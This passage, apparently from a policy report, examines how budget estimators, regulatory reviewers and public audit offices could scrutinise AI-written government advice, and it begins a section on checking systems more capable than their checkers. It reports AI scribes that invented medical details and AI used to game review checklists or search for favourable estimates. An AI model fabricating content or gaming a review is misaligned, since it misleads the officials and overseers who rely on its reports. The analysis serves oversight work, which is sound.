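The choice of baseline made a much bigger difference. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. Extending them counts as a cost under a current-law baseline, which assumes that they expire on schedule, but not under a current-policy baseline, which assumes that they continue. For example, if a tax credit that costs $10 billion a year is about to expire, replacing it with a $9 billion credit costs $9 billion a year against current law and saves $1 billion a year against current policy.

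CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) measures the enacted law against CBO's January 2025 baseline, which follows current law. It estimates that the law adds $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034, with revenue falling by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion. Measured against current policy, the same law reduces deficits by $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). Nearly all of the difference comes from the part written by the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes. By CBO's figures, that part costs $3,568 billion against current law and saves $194 billion against current policy, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025).

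There is a reasonable case for each baseline. Taxpayers would have experienced the expiry as a tax increase, and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said most of it would have hit families earning less than $400,000. CBO's baseline already assumes that most large benefit programmes continue after they legally expire, so it treats temporary tax cuts more strictly than temporary spending.

On the other hand, Congress had made the 2017 tax cuts look cheaper by setting many of them to expire. If it then measures the extension against current policy, the cost of the later years never appears in any score. This could happen again, because the 2025 law contains new tax breaks for tips and overtime that expire after 2028. CRFB estimates that making the law's temporary measures permanent would raise its cost to more than $5.6 trillion through 2034, before any dynamic effects.

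The baseline mattered because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. One of its limits, the Byrd rule, allows senators to object to provisions that would increase deficits beyond the period covered by the budget plan. The plan also limited how much the Finance Committee's part of the bill could add to deficits. Democrats asked CBO whether that part would add more than $1.5 trillion by 2034. Swagel (2025) answered in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that it would add nearly $3.5 trillion against CBO's baseline and would also increase deficits after 2034. In footnotes, he wrote that against the Senate's baseline it would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not increase them after 2034. The choice of baseline therefore determined whether the bill met the conditions for a simple-majority vote.

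Lindsey Graham, the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, chose the baseline. CBO has to follow two budget laws, from 1974 and 1985, when it builds its own baseline. Graham relied on section 312 of the 1974 law, which has the Senate determine spending and revenue "on the basis of estimates made by the Committee on the Budget". He also said that the budget plan gave him the authority, and that the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, had told him the decision was his. Democrats wanted to meet with the parliamentarian to contest the baseline, but a committee spokesperson told Deseret News (2025) that section 312 made the meeting unnecessary.

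The Senate settled the matter by vote on 30 June 2025. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Thune himself raised objections to the bill under the budget law and that the presiding officer rejected them. The officer ruled that he would uphold such an objection only if the Budget Committee's chair asserted a violation. Democrats appealed twice and lost both votes, 53 to 47.

The two parties disagreed about precedent. Republicans cited a 2012 extension of tax cuts and earlier baseline changes by Democratic chairs. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, replied that no chair had ever used this power in reconciliation, and that Congress had scored the 2012 extension against current law. The passage of section 312 that the presiding officer read out mentions estimates but not baselines, so its wording alone doesn't settle whether Graham was right. Ron Wyden, the senior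 Democrat on the Finance Committee, also criticized the tax part of the bill for using current policy for some provisions and current law for others, as The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling* reports.

CBO calculated both results. Its *Estimated Budgetary Effects of an Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) scored the Senate's draft against Graham's baseline and showed a saving of about $508 billion. Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Finance Committee, could therefore tell the Senate that CBO had found a large saving, while Merkley read out a letter in which CBO's director had found a large cost. Both quoted CBO correctly. Lucas had feared that dynamic scoring would weaken the agreement to use CBO's numbers, but the dispute that strained the agreement here was over a conventional estimate.

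### Baselines and models for AI advice

The housing ministry's $2 billion saving depends on the baseline in the same way. In the earlier example, the subsidy would cost $200 billion over ten years and the transfer $198 billion. If the subsidy's legal authority ran out after five years, a current-law baseline would include only about $100 billion for it, and the transfer would add about $98 billion to deficits. The AI system's calculations could be correct in both cases. An official who asks only how much the reform would save leaves the system to choose a baseline, and may never learn that it made a choice.

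The choice of model could matter too, because the saving is only 1% of the cost of the subsidy. If families lost some of the transfer as they earned more, a few might work less. If that reduced tax revenue by $0.3 billion a year, the loss of $3 billion over the decade would more than cancel the saving. The proposal's gross effect of about $40 billion a year would be too small to require a dynamic estimate under the US House rule. The Budget Committee's chair could still request one by designating the bill as major, and would have more reason to if he expected the result to help his side.

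AI makes it easy to search for a favourable method. With two baselines, three time periods and four economic models, a ministry could have an AI system produce 24 estimates of one policy and submit the most favourable. A scrutiny body that checked only the arithmetic would pass any of them. To prevent this, the body could publish its standard baseline, period and models before it receives proposals, and apply them to every proposal. If a minister or committee chair wanted a different baseline, the body could publish that result beside the standard one and name the person who asked for it. Opposition members should also have the right to request an estimate, as Merkley did.

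A more capable AI system might eventually settle some disputes about models, such as how much people work when their taxes fall, because these are questions of fact. It couldn't settle the baseline dispute, because even if it predicted the budget perfectly with and without the tax cuts, Congress would still have to decide whether a law that extends them should count as a change.

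## Reviewing an analysis that someone else has written: OIRA, the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board and similar reviewers

Reviewers such as the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) judge a government's impact assessment without making their own estimate. OECD's *Case studies of RegWatchEurope regulatory oversight bodies* describes a surge over the past 20 years in the number of reviewers that work at arm's length from ministers. Reviewing an assessment takes less work than rebuilding every figure, but reviewers depend on what the document, which AI can now write, reveals about the analysis behind it.

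### How three reviewers work

*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), written by OIRA's acting head at the time, describes how OIRA selects rules for review. Federal agencies send OIRA a list of planned rules, and it normally tells them within ten business days which ones are significant enough to review. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or for other reasons, such as conflicting with another agency's plans or raising new legal or policy issues.

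The agency then submits a complete draft with its analysis. For the largest rules, the analysis has to measure costs and benefits against a baseline and, where feasible, quantify the effects of alternatives. If the effects exceed $1 billion, the analysis must also include a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices, and generally has up to 90 days to finish its review. It can clear the rule, with or without changes, or return it for reconsideration. Agencies sometimes withdraw a rule themselves. They can't publish a significant rule until OIRA has finished, and if OIRA and the agency can't agree, the president decides.

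The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews draft impact assessments by the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The board is part of the Commission but works independently of the departments that write the assessments. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. After a negative opinion, the department revises the assessment and submits it again. For example, the board's second opinion on the impact assessment for sustainable investment disclosure rules was "positive with reservations" (*Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*). The Commission's political leaders can let a proposal go ahead even after two negative opinions.

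According to its *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*, the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee consists of economists and generalists from business and academia, appointed by the government through open competition. Departments send it an options assessment early in their work on a policy and, for regulations with significant effects, an impact assessment at the final stage. Once a rule is in force, they send a post-implementation review of whether the rule achieved its goals.

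The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinions and ratings explained* (2025) sets out the criteria. For the first two documents, the committee considers whether the government has a good reason to intervene, whether it has identified suitable options, and whether it has justified the one it prefers. If any of these is insufficient, the committee rates the whole assessment red, meaning not fit for purpose. Otherwise it gives a green rating. The committee does not comment on the merits of the policy, and ministers can go ahead despite a red rating.

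### Reviewers inside government

OIRA has more power than the UK committee because it sits inside the Executive Office of the President, but this also makes it less neutral. It can return a rule because the analysis is inadequate or because the rule conflicts with the president's policies. Clark writes that OIRA tries to finish every review quickly, "particularly as to rules that are deregulatory in nature". A reviewer concerned only with evidence would have no reason to hurry those rules more than others, since repealing a good rule can do as much harm as adopting a bad one.

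In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) defend OIRA's role. John Graham ran the office from 2001 to 2006 and Paul Noe was his counsellor, which they acknowledge may bias them. They point out that OIRA's career staff stay on when the president changes, and learn from reviewing many agencies' work. An agency devoted to one mission may overlook costs it imposes elsewhere, which OIRA is well placed to notice.

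These advantages don't make OIRA independent of the president. Graham and Noe themselves list making agencies responsive to his priorities among its benefits. In 2025 President Trump extended OIRA's review to historically independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, though not to the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. OIRA can therefore be a good check on an agency's mistakes when the White House has no stake in the answer, but it is a much weaker one when the White House wants the analysis to be true. The executive branch also keeps drafts from Congress during the review, so legislators who wanted the AI advice behind a president's programme checked would need another body.

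The UK committee has a less severe version of this problem. It reviews assessments by its own sponsor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but it does criticise the department in public. In November 2026 the committee's chair, Stephen Gibson, named the department in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* as one of four bodies with the most overdue post-implementation reviews.

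Earlier in the year the government had considered abolishing the committee. *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a Treasury official told legislators in March that the government was reviewing whether the committee's work had slowed reforms. City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog* reports that eight industry bodies objected. Brown and Aston, who lead the charity Sense About Science and the Royal Statistical Society respectively, asked the prime minister not to abolish the committee without first publishing proposals for the public and parliament to discuss.

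The committee was still working in late November. By then the chancellor had also restored the Better Regulation Executive, a joint unit of the Treasury and the prime minister's office. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) describes the unit's task as helping to cut the administrative costs of regulation by 25%. This differs from judging evidence, and a unit with a savings target has a reason to accept optimistic estimates of savings.

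### What the ratings measure

*How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), by the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, covers the 122 options and impact assessments the committee had reviewed since new rules arrived in 2023. The committee rated 70% green on first submission. Another 28% received an initial review notice, which sets out the committee's concerns and lets the department revise its work before the final rating. The remaining 2% were rated red immediately because the departments had already published them. After review, 95% of the assessments were green and six were red.

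Half of the Home Office's first submissions and 60% of the housing ministry's were not fit for purpose, compared with one in seven at the Department for Transport.

The increase from 70% to 95% is good evidence that departments respond to the committee's objections, but weak evidence that they make better policy. Suppose the committee objects that a department has considered only one option. The department could investigate a second option and perhaps adopt it, or add a few paragraphs explaining why a second option wouldn't work. Either response might turn a red rating green. A better test would be how often departments change their preferred option after a notice, but the ratings don't record that.

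A department can also get a green rating without a good plan for finding out whether its policy works. The committee grades monitoring and evaluation plans separately, from good to very weak, and these grades don't affect the overall rating. It graded about 16% of the plans weak or very weak, which it defines as providing inadequate support for decisions. Departments are often late with the later reviews that should compare a policy's results with its goals. They had 40 overdue in November 2026, down from 47 in May.

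The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) reports that the council found 41% of impact assessments acceptable in 2025, compared with around 60% in recent years. The council also issued 252 opinions, its highest number so far. The drop may mean that regulators did worse work, that the council became stricter, or that it received harder cases. The Swedish and UK bodies apply different standards, so the gap between 41% and the UK's 70% does not show that British assessments are better. The Swedish council plans to see assessments earlier and to ask regulators to resubmit deficient ones, so its results may soon improve for the same reason as the UK committee's.

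IIEA's *Improving Regulation Making Insights from Digital Policy* reports that the EU board found policy options to be, on average, the weakest part of the first drafts it reviewed. Some assessments considered too few feasible options, and some included options designed to make the preferred one look good. These findings are more informative than a pass rate because they suggest that officials often write the assessment after they have chosen the policy. The UK committee's newer rules are meant to prevent this by moving much of its work to an earlier stage, when a department is still comparing options.

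Better paperwork can still be useful to people outside the department. When the Commission proposed changes to roadworthiness tests for vehicles, many national governments used its impact assessment to question whether the benefits would exceed the costs in every country. Because the Commission had written down its assumptions, they could challenge specific ones without first having to work out what they were.

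### Avoiding review

A government can avoid a bad rating by not writing an assessment. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) reports that the Commission made 116 proposals in 2025 under the ordinary legislative procedure, the usual way of making EU law. Of these, 48 came from the Commission's published work programmes. The Commission has agreed that proposals in these programmes will, as a general rule, come with an impact assessment, but only 23 of the 48 did.

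| EU proposals in 2025 | In a work programme | Other proposals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an impact assessment | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| With a staff working document instead | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| With neither | 2 | 33 | 35 |
| **Total** | **48** | **68** | **116** |

A staff working document gives the Commission's evidence and justification for a proposal, but the Commission can publish it up to three months after the proposal, and the board does not scrutinise it in the same way as an impact assessment. The Commission says there are so many of these documents because it has made many proposals to simplify EU law, which it considers politically urgent. National governments accepted that a pure simplification might not need an impact assessment, but complained that the simplification packages also contained new policy.

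A missing assessment doesn't always mean the Commission avoided one, since some proposals only codify existing law or implement an international agreement. The Commission also published 741 delegated and implementing acts, which fill in the details of existing laws. None had an assessment, but most were routine, such as product authorisations. The share of proposals with an assessment rose from 15% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but both figures are below the 47% average since 2014.

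The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* examines three cases in which the Commission skipped impact assessments because of urgency. They concerned migrant smuggling, environmental rules for farmers, and companies' duties to prevent human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had interpreted urgency broadly, not justified it sufficiently to the public, and not properly documented its exemptions. It also had no procedure to ensure that urgent proposals were still based on evidence and consultation.

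The Commission replied that its rules on assessments are policy tools rather than binding law, and that it had collected the relevant evidence anyway. For the proposal on companies' duties, it relied partly on the earlier assessment for the law it now wanted to weaken. The civil society groups that had complained found this illogical because the earlier assessment had supported broad obligations. They argued that if circumstances had changed enough to justify narrower ones, the Commission needed new evidence.

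The three cases weren't equally urgent. The farming proposal followed widespread protests and became law in under two months, so a staff working document published at the three-month deadline would have come out after the vote. But the Commission made the smuggling proposals in November 2023, and they still hadn't become law when the Ombudsman reported about two years later. The Commission probably had time to assess them while legislators negotiated, even if it could not have done so before proposing them.

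The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission define what counts as urgent and create a procedure for urgent cases. A definition would help, but the Commission would still decide its own exemptions. Some national governments have asked whether the board could give an opinion when the Commission claims a proposal needs no assessment. OIRA already has a similar power, since it decides which rules are significant and need not accept the agency's view. A body that reviews AI policy advice should have this power, and should publish each exemption and the reason for it.

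EU courts are unlikely to close the gap. In a case brought by Amazon, the General Court held in November 2025 that EU legislators don't need an impact assessment in every circumstance and aren't bound by one. Even proof that an assessment had used overly optimistic assumptions would not be enough to show that the resulting law was disproportionate. US agencies face more legal risk. Graham and Noe cite a line of cases in which courts struck down rules because an agency had not weighed costs against benefits.

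### When AI writes the assessment

Reviewers used to be able to judge something about a document's analysis from the quality of its writing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of first drafts contain sound analysis, and that 80% of the sound drafts are well written, compared with 30% of the unsound ones. A reviewer can then be about 86% confident that the analysis in a well-written draft is sound, but only 40% confident for a badly written one. If AI makes every draft well written, the figure is 70% for all of them, and reviewers can no longer use writing quality to decide quickly which drafts need the closest reading.

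AI also makes it easier to write to a checklist. The UK committee publishes its criteria and its opinions, so a department could give both to a model and have it revise a draft until a simulated reviewer had no objections. This could save time when the model finds a real error, such as a double-counted benefit. But a model can also supply plausible reasons for rejecting an option that nobody in the department has seriously considered, and the share of green ratings would rise in either case.

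The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) was considering a tool that would give departments AI feedback before they formally submit an assessment. It said it didn't know whether this would improve their analysis or "just teach people to game the system".

The committee had also tried AI tools for its own work. They searched hundreds of its past opinions faster and more thoroughly than staff could, and produced acceptable first drafts of routine documents, but they were poor at judging assessments. The system objected to everything under one set of instructions and missed real gaps under more lenient ones. It could check whether an analysis followed the Treasury's method but not whether the assumptions made sense for the policy. Models have improved a great deal since those trials in 2025, so a newer one might do much better. The committee would still have to decide how critical a reviewer should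 be, and could test a model on old assessments whose flaws are now known.

The number of documents could become a problem before their quality does. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025) counts 77 submissions for the year. A few departments using AI could double that without hiring anyone, and could answer each objection with a hundred pages of new analysis. OIRA's reviews can take 90 days, while the US Department of Transportation wants to get a rule from idea to draft in 30. If submissions increase and the reviewer's capacity stays the same, either the queue will grow or each document will get less attention.

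AI could help stop ministries from skipping assessments, because a ministry that can draft an assessment in a day can no longer claim it lacks the time to write one. It may still lack the time to consult the people affected or collect new data, though, and an assessment without either might be worse than admitting that the government hasn't done the work.

The UK committee's rating guidance sets no separate standard for AI-written assessments, and its post about AI concerns its own use of the tools. Requiring departments to disclose AI drafting would be a sensible start, but reviewers would soon learn little from the disclosures if every department used AI. Changing what the reviewer checks would be more useful. A reviewer could pick a few important figures at random and ask for the data and calculations behind them. It could also question the responsible officials in person, without their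 AI system, to find out whether anyone in the ministry understands the analysis. To limit the number of submissions, it could adopt OIRA's requirement that each be a final draft representing the whole agency's views, and refuse to review several versions of the same proposal.

In the housing example, the ministry's assessment might compare the cash transfer with six alternatives, all described in convincing detail. The reviewer should concentrate on the most serious rival, repairing the existing subsidy. It could have its own AI system design the best repair it can, then ask the ministry why the transfer is better. If the ministry's repair were much more expensive than the reviewer's, that would suggest the ministry had included it only to make the transfer look good.

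The reviewer should also ask how the ministry will find out whether the transfer houses 40,000 more families. Under the UK committee's rules, the assessment could get a green rating even if the ministry had no good plan for counting them. A body that reviews AI policy advice should pass it only if it includes such a plan, because a model can write a persuasive forecast for any policy, and later results are among the few kinds of evidence its writing can't improve.

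## Auditing the system that gave the advice: what public audit offices have done with government algorithms

An auditor examines how an AI system came to give its advice and whether the people who run it have it under control. An estimator instead checks one recommendation and may find, for example, that the housing transfer would lose money. If an auditor finds that officials never tested the system on past policies, that finding is relevant to every recommendation the system has given them, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

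Audits can also cover much more advice for the same effort. If a ministry asks one system for 500 costings a year, no scrutiny body could redo them all. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that evaluations of a system can often be reused across many decisions, so the effort of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, says algorithm auditors can check the documents on how an organisation governs an algorithm, test the algorithm's outputs, or inspect its inner workings. Public audit offices have so far relied heavily on documents.

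### The steps of an algorithm audit

Auditors have two main public guides. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out 31 practices for agencies, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for auditors to ask about each. The other is a white paper by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. Jan Roar Beckstrom of the Norwegian office summarises it in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. An auditor using both guides might work in roughly the following order.

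An audit starts with an inventory of the systems the government uses, since auditors can't choose which to inspect without one. Departments compile these inventories themselves and often get them wrong, as GAO found when it checked 20 US agencies.

For each system they choose, the auditors establish its purpose and legal basis. Beckstrom suggests asking whether the agency has a clear goal for the system, because without one nobody can judge whether the system works. If consultants built it, he would also ask who will maintain it after they leave. EU law limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires, so an agency that defines the purpose vaguely will struggle to justify the data it uses.

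Auditors then check where the data came from and whether it is reliable. A common mistake is to test a model on the same data that developers used to build it. A model that detects errors in benefit claims might correctly classify 98% of the claims it was trained on but only 80% of new ones (these figures are invented). Auditors should therefore ask for results on data that the developers did not use to build the model.

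GAO wants agencies to measure performance with precise, reproducible metrics, for each component and for the whole system. If the documentation is good enough, an auditor with the right skills can reproduce the model and check whether the results match. Auditors can also compare the model with others. If a simple model that officials can explain performs as well, the agency has little reason to use an opaque one. Performance can decline as circumstances change, so GAO expects agencies to decide in advance how much change in the data and the model they will accept.

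Tests for bias compare how a system treats different groups, which requires enough people from each group. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticises the tests of a facial recognition system that lets residents register for online services, because the supplier's sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 2% of the people in some group. A test on 50 people from that group would have a 36% chance of finding no wrongful rejections. With 500 people, that chance would be close to zero.

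To check security, auditors look at who can get into the system and change its data. To check human oversight, they need to know which cases an official sees. The Dutch rent allowance algorithm, for example, pays out automatically when an application appears to meet all the conditions and sends the rest to an official. The official can approve a valid application that the algorithm failed to approve, but never sees the ones it approved by mistake, so auditors would have to sample the automatic payments as well.

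All these steps depend on records. Participants in a forum GAO held for its guide said agencies should give outside assessors test results, change logs, notes on key design choices and a copy of the model or its code. Beckstrom thinks auditors can sometimes work without highly specialised knowledge of AI, but only if the agency has thorough documentation and employs people who understand the model.

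### What the auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, was early to audit named algorithms. The government had no list of basic requirements for them, so the court published its own in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It then applied the list to nine algorithms at nine organisations, chosen mainly for their impact on the public and the risk of misuse. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court reported that three of the nine met all the requirements.

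The three that passed were an algorithm that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, one that checks benefit payments, and one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. One that failed was a police system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely, which the police did not check for bias. The identity data office could not verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. That office and the justice ministry's migration department had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the contractors who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

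These problems are specific enough to fix, and the state secretary for digitisation promised to work on them with the organisations. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the responses of the police and the migration service as particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. The audit also covered a small sample of nine algorithms and did not include the probation service. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised that service over the algorithms it used to assess whether prisoners would reoffend (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

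The court's next study covered more systems in less depth. It asked 70 government organisations for lists of their AI systems and held in-depth interviews with 11 of them, according to a presentation by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024). The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were still experimental. *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) reports that only 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of those in use, they did not know whether the results met expectations, and in some cases they had never set a goal.

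The organisations supplied these answers themselves, so the real situation may be worse. They classified most of their systems as minimal risk. The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that they had an incentive to do so, because systems in higher risk categories have to meet more requirements. Similarly, the European Commission decides for itself which proposals are too urgent for an impact assessment.

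The Australian National Audit Office examined how the country's tax office manages its AI. The tax office had built 43 models that were in use in May 2024, and the auditors looked more closely at the 14 put into use since July 2023. They found no evidence of continuous performance monitoring for those 14, and gaps in the records of how staff had made decisions about them. The tax office's own rules required an ethics assessment for each model, but it had not completed one for 74% of the models in use.

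The auditors rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective" and made seven recommendations. The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all of them in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). It was already planning a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026, so some of the 14 could have run for more than three years before that approach applied. The audit provides little information about the models' accuracy. The auditor-general, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office was starting with governance while it developed the ability to test AI tools in more depth.

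Ontario's auditors had more evidence about what AI systems produced. They reviewed how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. During selection, evaluators had tested each product on two simulated consultations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had some problem with accuracy. Nine invented information and suggested steps nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests, and 12 recorded the wrong drug, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

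Two consultations are far too few to rank the products, but they do show that errors were common. The province had these results and approved the suppliers anyway. Five of them had not submitted the required security and privacy assessments. The ministry in charge of AI accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, and the provincial purchasing agency accepted four of its five and part of the other.

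US audits have found similar gaps in management. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report that found the US tax agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. In October 2026 GAO published a report on the Defense Department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO examined the department's guidance and oversight and a selection of these uses, including automatic target recognition. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the department's chief AI officer define who does what in the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI, and how often the forum meets. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to implement earlier recommendations on AI.

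One weakness of audits is that their recommendations may not be binding. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI in Criminal Justice* that US agencies must respond to GAO's recommendations but don't have to follow them. They still think GAO has real influence, because of its reputation and the required replies.

The largest joint project so far examined governments' readiness for AI rather than particular systems. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) coordinated 12 audit offices, which reported in March 2026. According to the State Audit Office of Latvia's *The public sector of Latvia faces similar challenges in implementing artificial intelligence*, the offices asked about matters such as strategy, budgets, infrastructure and staff. A government could do well in all these areas and still use a bad model.

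### What a clean audit would establish

An audit can reliably establish whether documents exist, whether controls work, and how often a system is wrong on cases with known answers. The traffic fine algorithm's error rate is easy to audit because every fine has a correct recipient, the registered keeper of the vehicle. Auditors can check a sample of fines against the vehicle register and count the mistakes.

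The auditors cannot check a forecast for a new policy against an outcome that is not yet known. They could test the housing ministry's AI system on old policies instead, but a large language model's training data may include the results of those policies. The system could then appear to forecast well when it was only reproducing results from its training data. Beckstrom warns against this error of testing a model on the data used to build it, which is harder to avoid when that data includes much of the internet.

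The auditors could avoid the problem by using only policies whose results came out after the model's training ended, but they wouldn't find many. If they found 20 and the system forecast the cost of each to within an acceptable margin, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that figure assumes the next policy resembles those 20. A ministry that replaces its whole housing subsidy with cash may be making a change that none of them involved.

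Financial audits have a similar limit. Mökander (2023) argues in *Auditing of AI* that AI auditors can learn from how accountants and safety engineers have organised their audits. An accountant who signs off a company's accounts vouches for the figures but does not predict whether its next product will sell. An AI auditor could likewise state that the ministry used a documented model with a known error rate on past costings, and that officials checked its sources. That statement would not support the $2 billion saving.

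Failed audits are more informative than passed ones. If a ministry's officials can't say which model they used, or never checked whether the sources it cited exist, nobody should rely on the advice until someone has checked it independently. The advice may still be correct, but the ministry has given others no reason to believe so.

### Models that a supplier owns and updates

The Australian tax office built its own models, so its auditors could ask the developers for the records. Ministries that get policy advice from AI will mostly use general-purpose models from private companies, which are harder to audit at nearly every step. Auditors have no single purpose to judge such a model against. The ministry usually doesn't know what data the supplier trained it on, and the supplier may keep the model's design and test results secret.

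Even customers who ask how well a product works may not get an answer. Astrachan and colleagues interviewed Dan Clark, a prosecutor in Seattle, about a product that drafts police reports from body-camera footage. The supplier, Axon, refused to tell him how often the product made things up, and Clark decided not to accept reports written with it. A ministry can also refuse a product, but less easily if it already depends on the supplier. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) warns that the UK public sector relies on a small number of large technology companies.

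Model updates can also make an audit out of date before it is published. The Australian auditors counted models in use in May 2024 and published their report in February 2025. A supplier could easily replace a general-purpose model in those nine months, and the auditors' test results would then apply to a model the ministry no longer used. The new version might be better on average but worse at costing housing policy, and nobody would know without testing it.

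Caputo proposes a standard for deciding when an update to a government AI system amounts to a change in the rule it applies, which would require the agency to go through a new legal process. For policy advice, the ministry could keep a fixed set of old costings, run them through each new version before officials start using it, and give the results to the auditors. It should withhold some of these costings from the supplier, which could otherwise train the next version on the answers. The auditors would then need to check only whether the ministry ran the tests properly and how it responded to bad results. Contracts could also require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available for a period afterwards.

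None of this helps if officials use a different model from the one the auditors examine. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website Ontario's government had approved, but it accounted for 6% of staff use of such sites between April and August 2025. An audit of Copilot Chat alone would have missed the other 94%, which went to other popular sites. Ontario's auditors found this in data from a security tool that logs which sites staff visit. Other auditors should probably check the same kind of data before they trust an official inventory.

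### Records that would make a recommendation auditable

Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use in an official action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. This would suit an audit of the system. To audit a particular recommendation later, a scrutiny body would also need a record of how officials and the system produced it. For the housing proposal, the ministry would have to keep at least the following:

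| Record | What the ministry should keep | What an auditor could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings, any standing instructions and the date of use | Whether the ministry had tested this version |
| Prompts | Every prompt and reply, including the variants that officials rejected | Whether someone asked for a saving, and how many designs they tried |
| Sources | Copies of the documents the system used, because web pages change | Whether a real study supports the 80% claim rate |
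| Tools | Searches, code and spreadsheets, with their inputs and results | Whether the same calculation gives $2 billion again |
| Drafts | Each dated version of the advice | Whether a warning about rents disappeared before the minister saw it |
| Human edits | Who changed what, who approved it and what they checked | Whether anyone in the ministry examined the figures |

The ministry has to save the AI system's outputs, since rerunning the prompts may not reproduce them and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Code and spreadsheets are more useful to an auditor because they should give the same result each time. The ministry could therefore require the system to do every important calculation in saved code, instead of stating a figure in its reply.

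Software should record everything in this file automatically, because that would be more reliable than having officials assemble it by hand. The Australian auditors found gaps in record-keeping even for models the tax office had built itself, and an official using a chatbot to meet a deadline is likely to be less careful. Automatic records would also make it harder for someone to leave out the prompt in which they asked for a saving.

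Keeping complete records has two drawbacks. Prompts may contain personal data, which privacy law requires governments to minimise, and officials who know that auditors will read their prompts may switch to a chatbot on their own phones. The ministry could reduce both problems by removing personal details that the audit doesn't need and by letting only the auditors see the records for an initial period.

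The US Department of Transportation's seven-day limit on keeping most prompts and outputs is far too short for this purpose. The housing ministry claims a saving over ten years, so it should keep the file for at least that long. Otherwise, by the time anyone could compare the forecast with the result, the records needed to explain any error would be gone.

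## Checking advice from a system more capable than the checker

An audit can show that a ministry runs its AI system carefully, but someone still has to decide whether to believe a particular recommendation. If the system is better at policy analysis than anyone at the scrutiny body, redoing its work may not help, because the checkers' version would probably be worse. The checkers need tasks where confirming an answer is easier than finding it.

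### Why a proof is easier to check than a policy

Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that are easier to check than to find. A 3-SAT problem is a list of short conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With 50 variables, there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. Finding one that works could take a very long time, but anyone can quickly test a given combination against the list.

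The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language strict enough that a simple program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Running that program takes none of the skill needed to find the proof. A month earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents had shown that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and Lean confirmed that result too.

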